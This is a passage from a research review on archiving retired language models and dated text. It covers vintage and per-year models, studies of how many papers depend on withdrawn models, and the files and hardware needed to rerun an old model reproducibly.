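| How would a model of that period have answered a new question? | No | Roughly | Roughly, if the model is capable enough |
| Could changes in the source text explain a changed answer? | No | Only if its corpus is public | Yes, by training on text up to different dates |

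### Saved answers

Milička and colleagues, linguists in Prague, saved model output in two corpora. AI Brown holds about 27 million tokens in English, and AI Koditex holds about 21.5 million in Czech. Most of the output came from hosted models that providers might alter or withdraw. For comparison, the linguists also kept the human author's continuation of each passage they gave the models.

The linguists have already used the collection to trace one phrase, "a testament to the", which occurs 163 times per million in AI Brown and never in the human texts. It turns up in assistants from several companies but rarely or never in base models. Milička and colleagues suggest that developers train assistants partly on other assistants' output, which would spread such phrases from one company's assistants to another's.

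Nobody had to plan that search in advance, because every sample has a style, but not every sample contains a claim about a given topic. If none of the 500 English passages led a model to mention the atomic bombings, an analyst can't use the collection to find out what it would have said about them. The analyst also can't reword the question, or give the model the documents available at the time and ask what they support. The linguists saved only one continuation per passage at each temperature (with an extra setting for GPT-3.5), so nobody can run a proper null test on the continuations.

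Researchers can avoid having to rebuild a baseline by asking a model the right questions before it is retired and saving its answers. If someone had asked GPT-3 a thousand factual questions ten times each in 2023, the answers would now be a better baseline for those questions than any model researchers could build.

### Stand-ins

Milička and colleagues sampled davinci-002, OpenAI's replacement for GPT-3, in place of the original. They say it has all the original's characteristics, by which they mean that it continues text and was not trained as an assistant. That may be close enough for a study of style, but not for facts, because davinci-002's training data extends well over a year past GPT-3's. It is also a hosted model, so it can disappear as the original did.

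Meta's OPT-175B, from 2022, is a better candidate, since Meta built it to roughly match GPT-3 and offered researchers the weights. However, its corpus includes some text later than GPT-3's. An analyst could compare its output with whatever GPT-3 text people saved, though a good match wouldn't guarantee a match on questions nobody asked GPT-3.

A bigger problem is that models of the same age disagree. In the pre-election study of presidential judgements, most chatbots differed more from one another on a single day than from themselves 25 days later. If a 2023 Llama model and a 2026 version of ChatGPT give different accounts of the atomic bombings, the difference may come from the company rather than the year. Comparing several companies' 2023 open-weight models with the same companies' 2026 models would largely avoid this problem. It could provide good evidence of drift across the industry,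 but it wouldn't recover ChatGPT's 2023 answer.

### Training a new model on old text

A vintage model learns only from text published before a chosen date. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, with a cutoff just before the First World War. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger model, Talkie-1930. Luo and colleagues tested both models.

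| | 1913 model | Talkie-1930 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7.24 billion | 13 billion |
| Training corpus | 54 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Cutoff | 1913 | End of 1930 |
| HellaSwag, a common-sense test (guessing scores 25%) | 36.1% | 49.8% |
| Recall of events before the cutoff | 6.2% | 34.5% |
| Recall of events after the cutoff | 0.1% | 0.0% |

(The HellaSwag scores are for the base models. The recall scores are for versions trained to answer questions, and count an answer only if it gives the right year and a correct detail.)

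About 98% of the 1913 corpus comes from books in Harvard's library. Luo and colleagues kept works with a catalogue date of 1913 or earlier, then deleted modern additions such as library stamps and web addresses. They also built the model's vocabulary of word pieces from the old text. Because the corpus has only 54 billion tokens, which is very little by current standards, they trained on it about 2.6 times over. Levine and colleagues collected books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases, and used a program to filter out documents with anachronistic phrases. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because American works up to then are out of copyright.

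To check a cutoff, researchers can measure how much the description of an event surprises the model. If the model assigns probability $P$ to a description that is $B$ bytes long (about one byte per letter), then

$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\log_2 P}{B}$$

For the 1913 model, the average rose from 1.24 bits per byte for events before the cutoff to 1.60 for later ones. It did not rise for Llama 3.1, whose training data probably covered nearly all the events. This is good evidence that the 1913 model learned little about the later period, but an average can't rule out that a few later documents leaked into its training data.

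The recall test checks for individual leaks, but its near-zero results don't rule them out. A model that recalls only 6% of the events it should know would probably fail to recall most leaked ones too. Under a looser rule that ignored the year, the 1913 model recalled 20.3% of earlier events and 0.6% of later ones (about seven events).

The wording of a test also affects scores. When Luo and colleagues rewrote common-sense questions in 19th-century prose, the 1913 model's score rose from 36% to 40%, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. Tests written in modern English would therefore understate what a vintage model can do.

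### One model for each year

A cutoff of 1913 is far too early to help with drift in chatbots. Economists have built models with more recent cutoffs to avoid lookahead bias. A model that seems to predict share prices from 2015 news may have been trained on later text that revealed what happened next. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) introduced assistants with cutoffs from 1999 onwards.

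In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion weights and was trained on about 100 billion tokens. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion weights on up to a trillion tokens. They trained on the text in date order and saved a copy of the model at the end of each year.

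The DatedGPT design is better for studying drift than the series by Kelly and colleagues. Each later copy in that series has also had more training, so a change in its answers could reflect greater ability. DatedGPT uses the same recipe every year, so if its 2016 and 2022 models disagree, the cause must be the text or chance. Training two models on the same year's text from different random starting points would show how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

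Yan and colleagues used such models to measure hindsight. They had DatedGPT judge whether each of 61,290 headlines was good or bad news for a company's shares, once with a cutoff before the headline's year and once with the 2024 cutoff. The difference between the two judgements helped to predict the next day's return, with each standard deviation of difference corresponding to about 0.26 percentage points. Kelly and colleagues found no advantage from hindsight when they built monthly portfolios, so the effect depends on the task. Still, the result from Yan and colleagues is a good reason not to ask a current model to pretend it is 2015 and treat the answer as a baseline.

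Both groups' models are too weak for an auditor to learn much by asking them about mammograms. Kelly and colleagues write that removing hindsight lowers performance "very little". That is fair for HellaSwag, where their largest model scored 72% and Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 76%, but on easy science questions the scores were 54% and 82%. In tests by Yan and colleagues, the assistant versions of both series did no better than guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects such as history, law and medicine.

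Both series use text from Common Crawl. Yan and colleagues explain that its dates record when a crawler visited a page, so a page crawled in 2015 may date from the 1990s, though Kelly and colleagues describe them as publication dates. Filtering by crawl date keeps later text out, but the resulting 2015 model also reflects much older writing.

### Leaks and gaps

When asked who was US president in 1936, Talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several New Deal laws, some with the wrong dates. Levine and colleagues also found that it had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such information can come from a misdated document or a modern introduction to an old book.

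Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to their likely sources. Their model had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964. These likely came from *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882, and the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. Catalogues can date a series by its first volume, so the filter let much later volumes through. The team could trace the leaks because it had the corpus. Levine and colleagues did not release Talkie's corpus at launch. In a blog post about the model, Willison (2026) hoped they would release it, since the text is out of copyright.

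Scanning causes a different kind of damage. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate but has sometimes inserted modern facts into the old text.

*Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (Digital Humanities Now, 2026) points out that Talkie's cutoff is only the latest date in its corpus. This is also true of the 1913 model. Most of its text is from the nineteenth century, so its answers may be decades out of date for 1913.

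The surviving text is also a skewed sample of what people thought, because someone had to print it, a library had to keep it, and someone had to scan it. *Whose news critical methods for assessing bias in large historical datasets* identifies voices that are over- or under-represented in a newspaper collection and traces the imbalance to the digitisation process. *The Archive is Not a Toy* (Polay, Farr and Jack, 2026) argues that white, male, elite voices dominate Talkie's corpus and that Talkie presents bigotry as historical truth, according to the summary in Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026). An accurate baseline for 1930 would have to include bigoted views, but a skewed corpus can make them seem more widely shared than they were. Agreement between the two vintage models wouldn't rule out this skew, because Talkie also draws on Harvard's collection, as Harvard Magazine's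 *Harvard Data Trained This AI Model* reports.

Modern material can enter again when developers teach the model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues began with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate Talkie's replies and trained Talkie further on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an earlier version replied in listicles. Talkie's recall of events before 1931 rose from 2.9% in the base model to 34.5% in the conversational one. Most of the increase is probably because base models are bad at answering questions, but some of the facts could have come from Claude.

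Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting an answer for training only if all its words came from a passage published before the cutoff, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, and people checked them. Yan and colleagues applied a similar rule to each year's web pages. Such rules keep out modern vocabulary, but a modern model can still influence which facts the examples emphasise.

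### Could archives keep the text and skip the models?

A custodian with little money might store dated text and leave later researchers to train whatever models they need. Those researchers could choose any cutoff, use better methods than the original developers had, and train several copies to see how much the answers vary by chance. They would also know exactly what text each model was trained on, which nobody outside OpenAI knows for GPT-4. A capable model built this way would be better than a retired chatbot for finding out what the texts of 2021 supported.

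Small models are already cheap to build. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes a hobby project that built a model with 340 million weights and a 1900 cutoff for about $80. Each DatedGPT model took around 2,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor, which would cost about $4,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, which they think is enough to match GPT-3.5.

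Even at that level, the result would not be GPT-3.5. OpenAI chose the corpus, filtered it, and rewarded some answers over others, and it hasn't published enough for anyone to repeat those steps. For example, GPT-4o was more prone to delusional behaviour than GPT-4 Turbo, and a researcher couldn't recover that difference from the web pages of 2023. If a rebuilt model called the atomic bombings a matter of dispute and today's ChatGPT did not, the comparison would suggest that ChatGPT's answer departs from what the older texts supported, but it couldn't show that ChatGPT had ever given the balanced answer.

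Without the original, nobody can check how good the reconstruction is either. Luo and colleagues could not exactly reproduce their own first version's answer about the Civil Rights Act with their second. Rebuilt models need keeping too: when Kelly and colleagues wanted to test DatedGPT, they couldn't find its weights and had to copy the published scores. (Yan and colleagues now give a download address.)

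It is therefore reasonable to discard some base models on the grounds that they can be rebuilt, provided their developers published the corpus and training code and someone has kept both. This reasoning does not extend to commercial assistants. Relying on rebuilding also makes the loss of dated text more serious, because a later model cannot replace a page that nobody saved.

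## How much published research depends on models that have been withdrawn?

Outsiders can no longer rerun Chen and colleagues' comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI shut down both versions of GPT-3.5 in September 2024 and the March version of GPT-4 in March 2026, according to a user's list in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on the company's developer forum. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine BIT, reports that the June version of GPT-4, gpt-4-0613, was shut down on 23 October 2026 along with several other old models.

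Published results like these are among the few measurements of how earlier models answered, but nobody can reproduce them without the old models. Two studies from autumn 2026 estimate how many papers depend on models that have been withdrawn.

### Papers on language technology

*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers published since 2018 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive for research on language technology. The team used Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, to list from the text of each paper every model that the researchers had run, leaving out models they only cited. The team checked 425 of these entries against the papers, and 94.6% were accurate. A second model given the same task agreed with the first 96.7% of the time.

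They then recorded the status of the hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 24 June 2026, using the companies' own pages. In all, 20,575 papers used at least one of these models, and 95% of those papers used one from OpenAI.

| Hosted models from the three companies | Papers | Share of the 20,575 | Share of all 74,029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one deprecated version | 14,723 | 71.6% | 19.9% |
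| At least one version already shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% | 9.5% |
| Every one already shut down | 1,348 | 6.6% | 1.8% |

Only the last row counts papers for which none of the hosted-model experiments can be rerun. A paper counts toward the second row even if its only withdrawn model was a comparison run alongside ten others, and Dong and colleagues did not record what each model was used for. Even the last row's figure may be slightly too high, since some of OpenAI's old models have stayed available longer on Azure.

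The middle row is also out of date. According to the shutdown dates that Dong and colleagues collected, every model under notice in June will be withdrawn by 11 December 2026. If the companies keep to those dates, the share of these papers that used a withdrawn model will have risen from 34.3% to 71.6% in under six months.

Most of the matching depends on an assumption, because few researchers say exactly which version they used. Of 56,359 mentions of hosted models, only 14% gave an exact snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The team dated another 58% by model family, reasoning that providers usually withdraw a whole family at once. This works badly for GPT-4o, which 6,502 papers used. As of June, OpenAI had announced a shutdown date for the May 2024 version but not for the August and November ones, so a paper that lists only "GPT-4o" may or may not have used a version with a shutdown date.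 Dong and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because they could not date the remaining 28% of mentions, many of which give only the name "ChatGPT". Leaving those mentions out does lower the figures, but dating by family name could make them either too high or too low.

### Papers on medicine and biology

In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched PubMed, the main database of biomedical research, for original articles on AI from January 2022 to March 2026. They collected more than 60,000 abstracts (the paper gives two different totals) and used GPT-4o to identify the existing models that each study had applied to a biomedical task. They dropped names too vague to date, such as plain "ChatGPT", and kept the 50 most common models. That left 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers, where a paper that names three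 models counts as three mentions.

In 3,715 of the mentions, or 41.6%, the model had already been retired when the paper came out or had a retirement date within the next two years. In 256 of these, the model had already been retired by the day of publication, including 32 of the 63 papers on GPT-3 and 57 of the 172 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Presumably the authors ran their experiments while the models were available, and the models were retired during writing and peer review.

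The main limit of the study is that it covers only abstracts. Authors often leave the exact version for the methods section, and a team that used GPT-4 just to sort its data might not mention it in the abstract at all. Dropping "ChatGPT" also removes some of the papers that would be hardest to rerun. The 41.6% is probably too low by now in any case. GPT-4o had no retirement date when Wolfrath and colleagues did their count, and Batista reports that OpenAI will withdraw some versions of it on 14 January 2027. (Their own extraction relied on a GPT-4o snapshot, so it will eventually be impossible to rerun as well. Anyone with the hardware can repeat the extraction that Dong and colleagues did with Gemma.)

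### Two percentages that measure different things

The 34.3% figure for language technology and the 41.6% figure for biomedicine aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of papers and the second is a share of model mentions. The first also leaves out papers that used only open-weight models, while 12% of the biomedical mentions are of open-weight models, which have no retirement date, and another 10% are of products such as Microsoft Copilot that have no dated versions. Without those two groups, the biomedical figure would be about 54%.

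The studies also count different events. Dong and colleagues asked whether a model had been withdrawn by a fixed date, however old the paper was. Wolfrath and colleagues asked whether it was withdrawn within two years of the paper's publication, including withdrawals that were still to come. A July 2023 paper that used the March version of GPT-4 counts toward Dong's 34.3% but would not count toward Wolfrath's 41.6%, because the model lasted more than two years after publication. A March 2026 paper that used GPT-5 would count only toward the 41.6%, because OpenAI plans to withdraw that model on 11 December.

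### What stops a rerun

Neither team tried to rerun any experiments. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to do so for software engineering research in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*. Dong and colleagues cite them as finding that none of 85 studies relying on OpenAI models could be fully reproduced, but they get both the number and the models wrong.

Angermeir and colleagues started with 85 articles from two 2024 conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI models, and 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data. Only five of the 18 could be run. The team partly reproduced two of the five and fully reproduced none. Whether the other 80 articles could have been reproduced is unknown.

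Withdrawn models were one of several causes. Among the 18 studies that looked complete, the team lists missing files in six, conflicts between software library versions in six, other code faults in five and withdrawn models in five (the text of the paper says "at least four"). Three of the five studies with withdrawn models never ran, and each of those three had at least one other fault, so keeping the models would probably not have been enough to make those studies run. Of the full set of 85 articles, 35 came with no code or data, and eight did not identify the model.

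This is the best evidence that preserving models would not be enough to make research reproducible. The sample is small and covers only one field, but computer scientists ought to be better than most at sharing working code.

### Rerunning an experiment or replicating its conclusion

Researchers use "reproduce" and "replicate" in contradictory ways. Here, rerunning an experiment means using the same model, prompts, data and settings to see whether the same result appears. Replicating its conclusion means testing the same claim with a different model. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) calls a finding robust if it holds across several models.

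A finding can survive the withdrawal of the model behind it if other models reproduce it. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 could reproduce the results of published studies, then repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.1. The three models reached the original study's qualitative conclusion in 80%, 81% and 83% of cases, respectively. If Anthropic retired Opus 4.7, the other two models' results would still support the broad finding. The details would be less secure, because Opus came very close to the original effect size in 24% of studies, compared with 34% for GPT-5.5 and 31% for GLM-5.1.

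Some conclusions don't hold when a study is repeated without its original model. Ahmed and colleagues developed a way of adding information to a prompt so that a model would write better summaries of computer code. They tested it mostly on code-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's withdrawn Codex models. Angermeir and colleagues could test the method only on GPT-3.5 Turbo, probably in a newer version than the original study had used. It still helped slightly with Java, but with Python and PHP it did worse than the simpler prompts it was meant to improve on.

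If the claim was that the method improves summaries by language models in general, the evidence was too narrow, and readers can see that without access to Codex. The failure on GPT-3.5 Turbo has no bearing on the narrower claim that the method improved the summaries Codex wrote. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) makes the same point about psychology, where findings from GPT-4 do not automatically hold for Llama or Claude. Many papers would need no archive if their authors had tested more models or claimed less.

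Researchers need a retired model to check claims about that model. They cannot use a newer one to check, for instance, a hospital's evaluation of a chatbot it used in 2024 or a claim that a particular product has drifted.

Researchers also need the old model to find out why a replication failed. Pan and colleagues reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other programming languages. They didn't say which version of GPT-4 they used, so Angermeir and colleagues chose gpt-4-0613 when they repeated the experiment. They ran it 15 times, and a typical result was about 52%, with none above 56%. The gap could come from a difference between versions, a mistake in the original study or some detail of the set-up. OpenAI has since withdrawn gpt-4-0613 too, so outsiders can't repeat the rerun.

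It is sensible to rerun a study on its original model before trying a new one. *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026) takes this approach to an earlier study of how well GPT-4 finds security flaws in smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain. The earlier study had used three GPT snapshots that OpenAI was about to shut down. The plan was to confirm the original results under the same conditions before trying models from other families. That way, a different answer from a new model can't be blamed on a fault in the original experiment. But the rerun is possible only while the old model is still running, so someone has to decide before the shutdown date that a finding is worth checking.

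### Which remedies would help?

Dong and colleagues propose a checklist for authors to complete for each model they use. For a hosted model, authors would report the exact version, the date and platform of access, the prompts and settings, any announced shutdown date, and a plan for what a reader can do after the model is retired. They compared it with four existing checklists, including those of the AI conferences NeurIPS and AAAI, and found that none covers shutdown dates or plans for retirement. The plan can be to release the raw outputs, to name an open-weight substitute and report its results, or to state that exact replication will be impossible. The third option lets authors comply without preserving anything, though readers would at least know that they can't replicate the work exactly.

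Giving exact version names is the easiest remedy, and there is no good reason for 86% of mentions to lack them. A version name would have ruled out one explanation for the gap in the Python results, though it can't bring back a withdrawn model. Journals would also need to check what authors submit. Angermeir and colleagues looked at software engineering papers whose code had earned a badge marking it as reusable, and about half no longer met the badge's requirements a year later.

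Saved outputs let other people redo a study's analysis and find errors in it, but they are much less useful for finding errors in the experiment. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight open models by how consistently they described the structure of the same prompt. All eight ran on one company's service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. Sarkar had kept 293 raw outputs and could still use them to show that two equally reasonable ways of merging repeated runs gave different scores for four of the eight models. But Sarkar could not tell from the files why another model, DeepSeek V3.1, had failed on all 27 logged attempts. Sarkar suspects that the test program timed out too soon, but can't check because the service has retired that model as well.

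An open-weight substitute can support a claim about language models in general, but not one about GPT-4. It is most useful if researchers run it alongside the hosted model and record the difference before the hosted model is withdrawn. A later researcher can then rerun the substitute, confirm that it still gives the published result, and test variations. Half of the 85 articles that Angermeir and colleagues reviewed included no comparison with an open model.

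Archiving the weights is the only remedy that allows a true rerun, which also requires the original prompts, data and code. The software and hardware are a separate problem. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend that researchers whose work has to last, such as those supporting clinical guidelines, choose open-weight models and deposit the weights with the paper. Thousands of separate deposits would be wasteful, but a shared archive of fairly small models could serve a large part of the literature. Dong and colleagues found that models with 7 or 8 billion weights account for 44% of the mentions of open-weight models whose size they could determine.

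Only the provider can preserve the weights of a hosted model. OpenAI's dominance, which Dong and colleagues present as a danger, would make preservation easier because a few dozen snapshots from the company would cover most of the hosted-model experiments they counted.

Demand for those snapshots would probably be modest. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) tracked 62 models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them. Scientific use peaked about four years after release for models from 2019 but only a year and a half after release for those from 2023. Withdrawal is unlikely to be the main reason for the earlier peak, because a model's release year was a better predictor of how long scientists used it than whether its weights were open. Scientists mostly move on to newer models. Trišović measured use in new research, which doesn't show how often someone will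 need to check an old result, but it suggests that access on request, as Johnson and Obradovich proposed, would be enough.

### When the model is only one part of the method

All these remedies assume that a researcher sends prompts to a model and records the answers. The research software that Cohen discusses does much more. The main example is Claude Science, an Anthropic application that searches journals and databases through "connectors", follows written instructions called "skills" for particular kinds of analysis, and runs AI agents such as The Reviewer, which checks for errors like invented citations.

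Suppose a doctor used an application like this to review the evidence on mammograms and wrote in the methods section that the work was done with Claude in September 2026. A reader would not know which databases the program searched, which trials it found and set aside, or which instructions it followed. Cohen points out that even a list of connectors shows only which sources the program could have consulted. If the review left out an important trial, the reader couldn't tell whether the database lacked it, the search missed it or an agent misjudged it. Even if Anthropic kept the model forever, that wouldn't settle the question, because the databases would have changed.

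Some of the missing material would be easy to keep. Skills are small text files, and Claude Science already stores a record with each result, containing the code, the computing environment, a plain description of the steps and the conversation with the model. Cohen would add an agent called The Librarian to gather such records into a file that a university could archive with the article. The file should also include the raw logs, because a model's summary of its own work may leave out the step that went wrong. Libraries would have to collect all this from researchers' own systems, and Cohen accepts that this would intrude on their work more than archiving a finished article.

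## What must be saved for an old model to run again, and what does it cost?

Cohen doubted that libraries could keep an enormous hosted model working by emulating its old machine or migrating it to newer formats. But a company that still has the weights could store even a very large model for a few thousand dollars a year. To run it again, the company would also need some much smaller files, saved while the model was in service. Keeping the model ready to answer questions would cost hundreds of times more than storing it.

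### Keeping a file usable

Archivists often plan digital preservation around a standard called the Open Archival Information System, or OAIS. According to Dublin Core, a metadata organisation, it began in the early 1990s with space agencies, whose mission data faced the same long-term problems as cultural records. The current edition, ISO's *Space Data System Practices* (2025), defines an archive as an organisation that has accepted responsibility for preserving information and making it available to a "designated community", the people it expects to serve. ("Open" refers to how the standard's authors developed it. An OAIS archive can restrict access.)

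Under this standard, information counts as preserved only if those people can understand and use it. A drive of weights that nobody can load would not qualify. An archive also keeps "representation information", which is whatever a later user needs to interpret the stored data. The 2025 edition introduces preservation objectives to make it easier to test whether material is still understandable. For a drift baseline, a suitable objective might be that a researcher in 2040 can put a new question to the model and get answers within a stated tolerance of those it would have given in 2026.

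The custodian checks fixity by computing a hash of each file on arrival and again at intervals. This works better for weights than for the archived web pages described earlier, because a file of weights should never change. A hash can't repair a damaged file, so the archive also needs other copies that don't share the same risks. If each of three copies had a 1% chance of failing in a year, and the failures were unrelated, the chance of losing all three would be one in a million. But if all three were in one cloud account, and there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that somebody would close it, that risk alone would be a thousand times larger.

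Intact files can still become unreadable as software changes. Migration converts the file to a current format, while emulation leaves it unchanged and makes a modern computer behave like the old one. *An Overview of Emulation as a Preservation Method* (Kaltman, Schwaid-Lindner et al., 2025) reports that libraries and museums increasingly use emulation. In *Preserving Secondary Knowledge*, Rechert and Gieschke (2024) explain that migration requires specialists to convert the file while people still understand the old format, whereas emulation needs little work now but requires future users to operate an obsolete system. Much of the practical advice about that system may be on forums that no longer exist. Rechert and Gieschke built a prototype in which a language model operates the old software for the user. They warn that later models may "forget" old systems as newer topics fill their training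 text, which would be another reason to keep an old model.

An archive also has to decide which properties of an object must survive. A reader interested only in the words of a letter doesn't need the colour of the paper. For a drift baseline, the essential property is how likely the model is to give each possible answer. Its speed and the design of the chat window don't matter, though a historian of the product would want both.

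### The files a language model needs

| What to save | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Weights | The model is gone, and retraining would produce a different one |
| Architecture (how the weights fit together) | Nobody knows which calculations to do with the weights |
| Tokenizer (splits text into numbered tokens) | The model receives the wrong numbers and produces nonsense |
| Chat template (marks where each message begins and ends) | The model may continue the question instead of answering it |
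| System prompt | The model answers differently from the product people used |
| Sampling settings, including temperature and reasoning | Answers vary more or less than they used to, or lean a different way |
| Safety filters | The model answers questions that the product would have blocked |
| Tools, such as web search | The model can't look anything up, or looks it up on today's web |
| Software record | The code won't run, or runs with different default settings |
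| Hardware record | Nobody can reproduce the original rounding errors |
| Reference outputs | Nobody can check that the restored model matches the original |
| Documentation | Later users don't know the model's cutoff or what each file is for |

The weights take up nearly all the space, but some small files, such as the tokenizer, are just as hard to replace. A model's first layer has a separate set of weights for each numbered token, so if a different tokenizer gives the word "war" the number that used to mean "apple", the model will process "apple". *Inherited Weights* (2026) notes that changing the tokenizer requires retraining that layer. Tokenizers also suit the text they were built for. *TimeCapsule* (2026) reports that modern ones split the old spelling "connexion" into "con", "nex" and "ion", and uses a custom tokenizer for its model of historical English.

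A chat template can cause a less obvious fault by inserting the current date into the system prompt, as the one for Llama 3.2 normally does. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same tests over two calendar days and found that up to 37.6% of prompts produced different text for this reason alone. These changes looked just like the differences between chips that they were trying to find. An archived model whose template still fetched the date would receive a different prompt every day, and in 2040 it would receive a date many years after its training ended. The custodian should set the template to a fixed date and record that date.

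Search is the hardest part to save. If a chatbot looked up mammogram guidelines before answering, its answer depended on a search engine's index that nobody outside the search company can copy. Giving the restored model access to today's web would mix old weights with new evidence. The custodian can save the search results the model received for the reference questions. Without those results, the custodian has to test the model with search turned off.

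Recording software versions is necessary but may not be enough. Tonkin and Tourte's *Challenges in Data Preservation for AI and ML Systems* cites a study which found that the same machine-learning experiment is likely to give significantly different results on different cloud platforms. A container, which packages a program with the libraries it needs, prevents many of these problems. But it doesn't include the graphics processor (GPU) or the driver that controls the GPU, so the container may stop working when the custodian replaces the hardware.

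*Algorithms, Archives, and the Layers We Usually Forget*, by the archivist who writes as metaarchivist, proposes also keeping the training code and its settings. Those files help explain or rebuild a model, but running it doesn't require them. The Kenyan speech-recognition project described in *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) stores each model's weights, configuration and tokenizer in one file, which is enough to run the model with compatible software. Continuing its training requires separate files that record the state of the training run.

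Many open-weight models are modified versions of other models, and some developers publish only the modifications, which are useless if the parent model disappears. *Visible but Not Yet Curatable* (2026) therefore lists evidence of the parent model as one of four things a library needs from a model's public record, along with a clear identity, links to related publications, and the released files.

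### Lessons from particle physics

Physicists have already had to make trained models usable by people who didn't build them. Teams at the Large Hadron Collider use machine learning to pick out interesting particle collisions. Other physicists later want to apply the same selection to theories the original team never considered, and they need the trained model to do so.

The *Les Houches guide to reusable ML models in LHC analyses*, written by a group of these physicists in 2023 (Araz, Buckley and colleagues), advises against storing models in Python's "pickle" format, because a pickle file works only in Python and may depend on particular versions of other software. For neural networks the guide favors ONNX, an exchange format that many programs can read. But it notes that industry developed ONNX for moving models between current systems, with little thought for the long term, so archives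 will have to re-export their files periodically and check that the outputs stay the same. For that check, the guide asks teams to publish sample inputs with the model's correct outputs.

Two searches by the ATLAS experiment show why the extra material matters. In one, the team published its model with code for preparing the inputs and plots of the scores it should produce, and an outside group reproduced the selection well. In the other, the team published its networks in ONNX, also with some code, but the networks needed 65 inputs, including a score from another algorithm that outsiders couldn't run. Developers of five analysis tools tried to implement the search, and all of them found discrepancies with the published figures, some of which appeared before they had applied the network. Similarly, an archive might have all of a chatbot's weights and still fail to reproduce what users saw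 because the chatbot's safety filter was never published.

Buckley, Corpe and colleagues (2026) put some of this advice into practice in *Enabling stable preservation of ML algorithms in high-energy physics with petrifyML*. Their program, petrifyML, converts models from formats common in physics into ONNX or, for some simple models, into ordinary C++ or Python code that needs no machine-learning software. It can then compare the old and new versions by running both on the same inputs, or write a script that does so. In tests, the ONNX versions' outputs differed from the originals by less than one part in a million, and the plain-code versions matched exactly. The team couldn't run this comparison for its largest models because the original software was nearly impossible to use outside the ATLAS experiment.

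The project also found that a preservation format can cause its own problems. For a time, the newest version of ONNX saved files by default in a form that the newest version of the program usually used to run them could not open. Users can avoid this by choosing an older version of the format. Original model files were also often unavailable because teams hadn't published them or had lost them.

Most of these models' converted files are a few megabytes, and the largest are around 200 MB, about a ten-thousandth the size of a language model with a trillion weights. Plain code is already impractical for the largest physics models, one of which would take more than 30 million lines. But much of the advice doesn't depend on size. An archive of language models can convert the weights to a simple documented format, confirm that every number is unchanged, and test the result against saved outputs.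 Deciding whether the test has succeeded is harder, because a physics model usually returns one score or a few, whereas a language model makes hundreds of choices in a row and each affects the next.

### Why the same weights can give different answers

Even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token, the same weights and prompt often produce different text from one run to the next because computers round the results of their calculations.

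Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give a simple example using a 16-bit number format whose largest value is 65,504:

$$(65504 - 65504) + 1 = 1 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 65504 + (-65504 + 1) = 0$$

In the second sum, the format cannot store −65,503, so the computer rounds it to −65,504 and the 1 disappears. A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every step, and different chips add them in different orders. In another of the team's examples, the same short calculation gives 0 on one Nvidia GPU and 0.002 on another.

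Such errors matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one set-up. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model wrote a different word and continued the text from there.

Cooper and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave maths and science problems to three models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, on three types of GPU. Depending on the model and the test, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least one pair of GPUs. Their measurements also allow a rough estimate of the effect of an answer's length. Moving to another GPU typically shifted the gap between the two leading tokens (the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities) by about 0.063. For small gaps, the chance that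 the two tokens are within a distance $x$ of each other is roughly $0.1x$. Half of the shifts go in the direction that could change the winner, so the chance of a switch at any one token is about

$$p \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.1 \times 0.063 \approx 0.003$$

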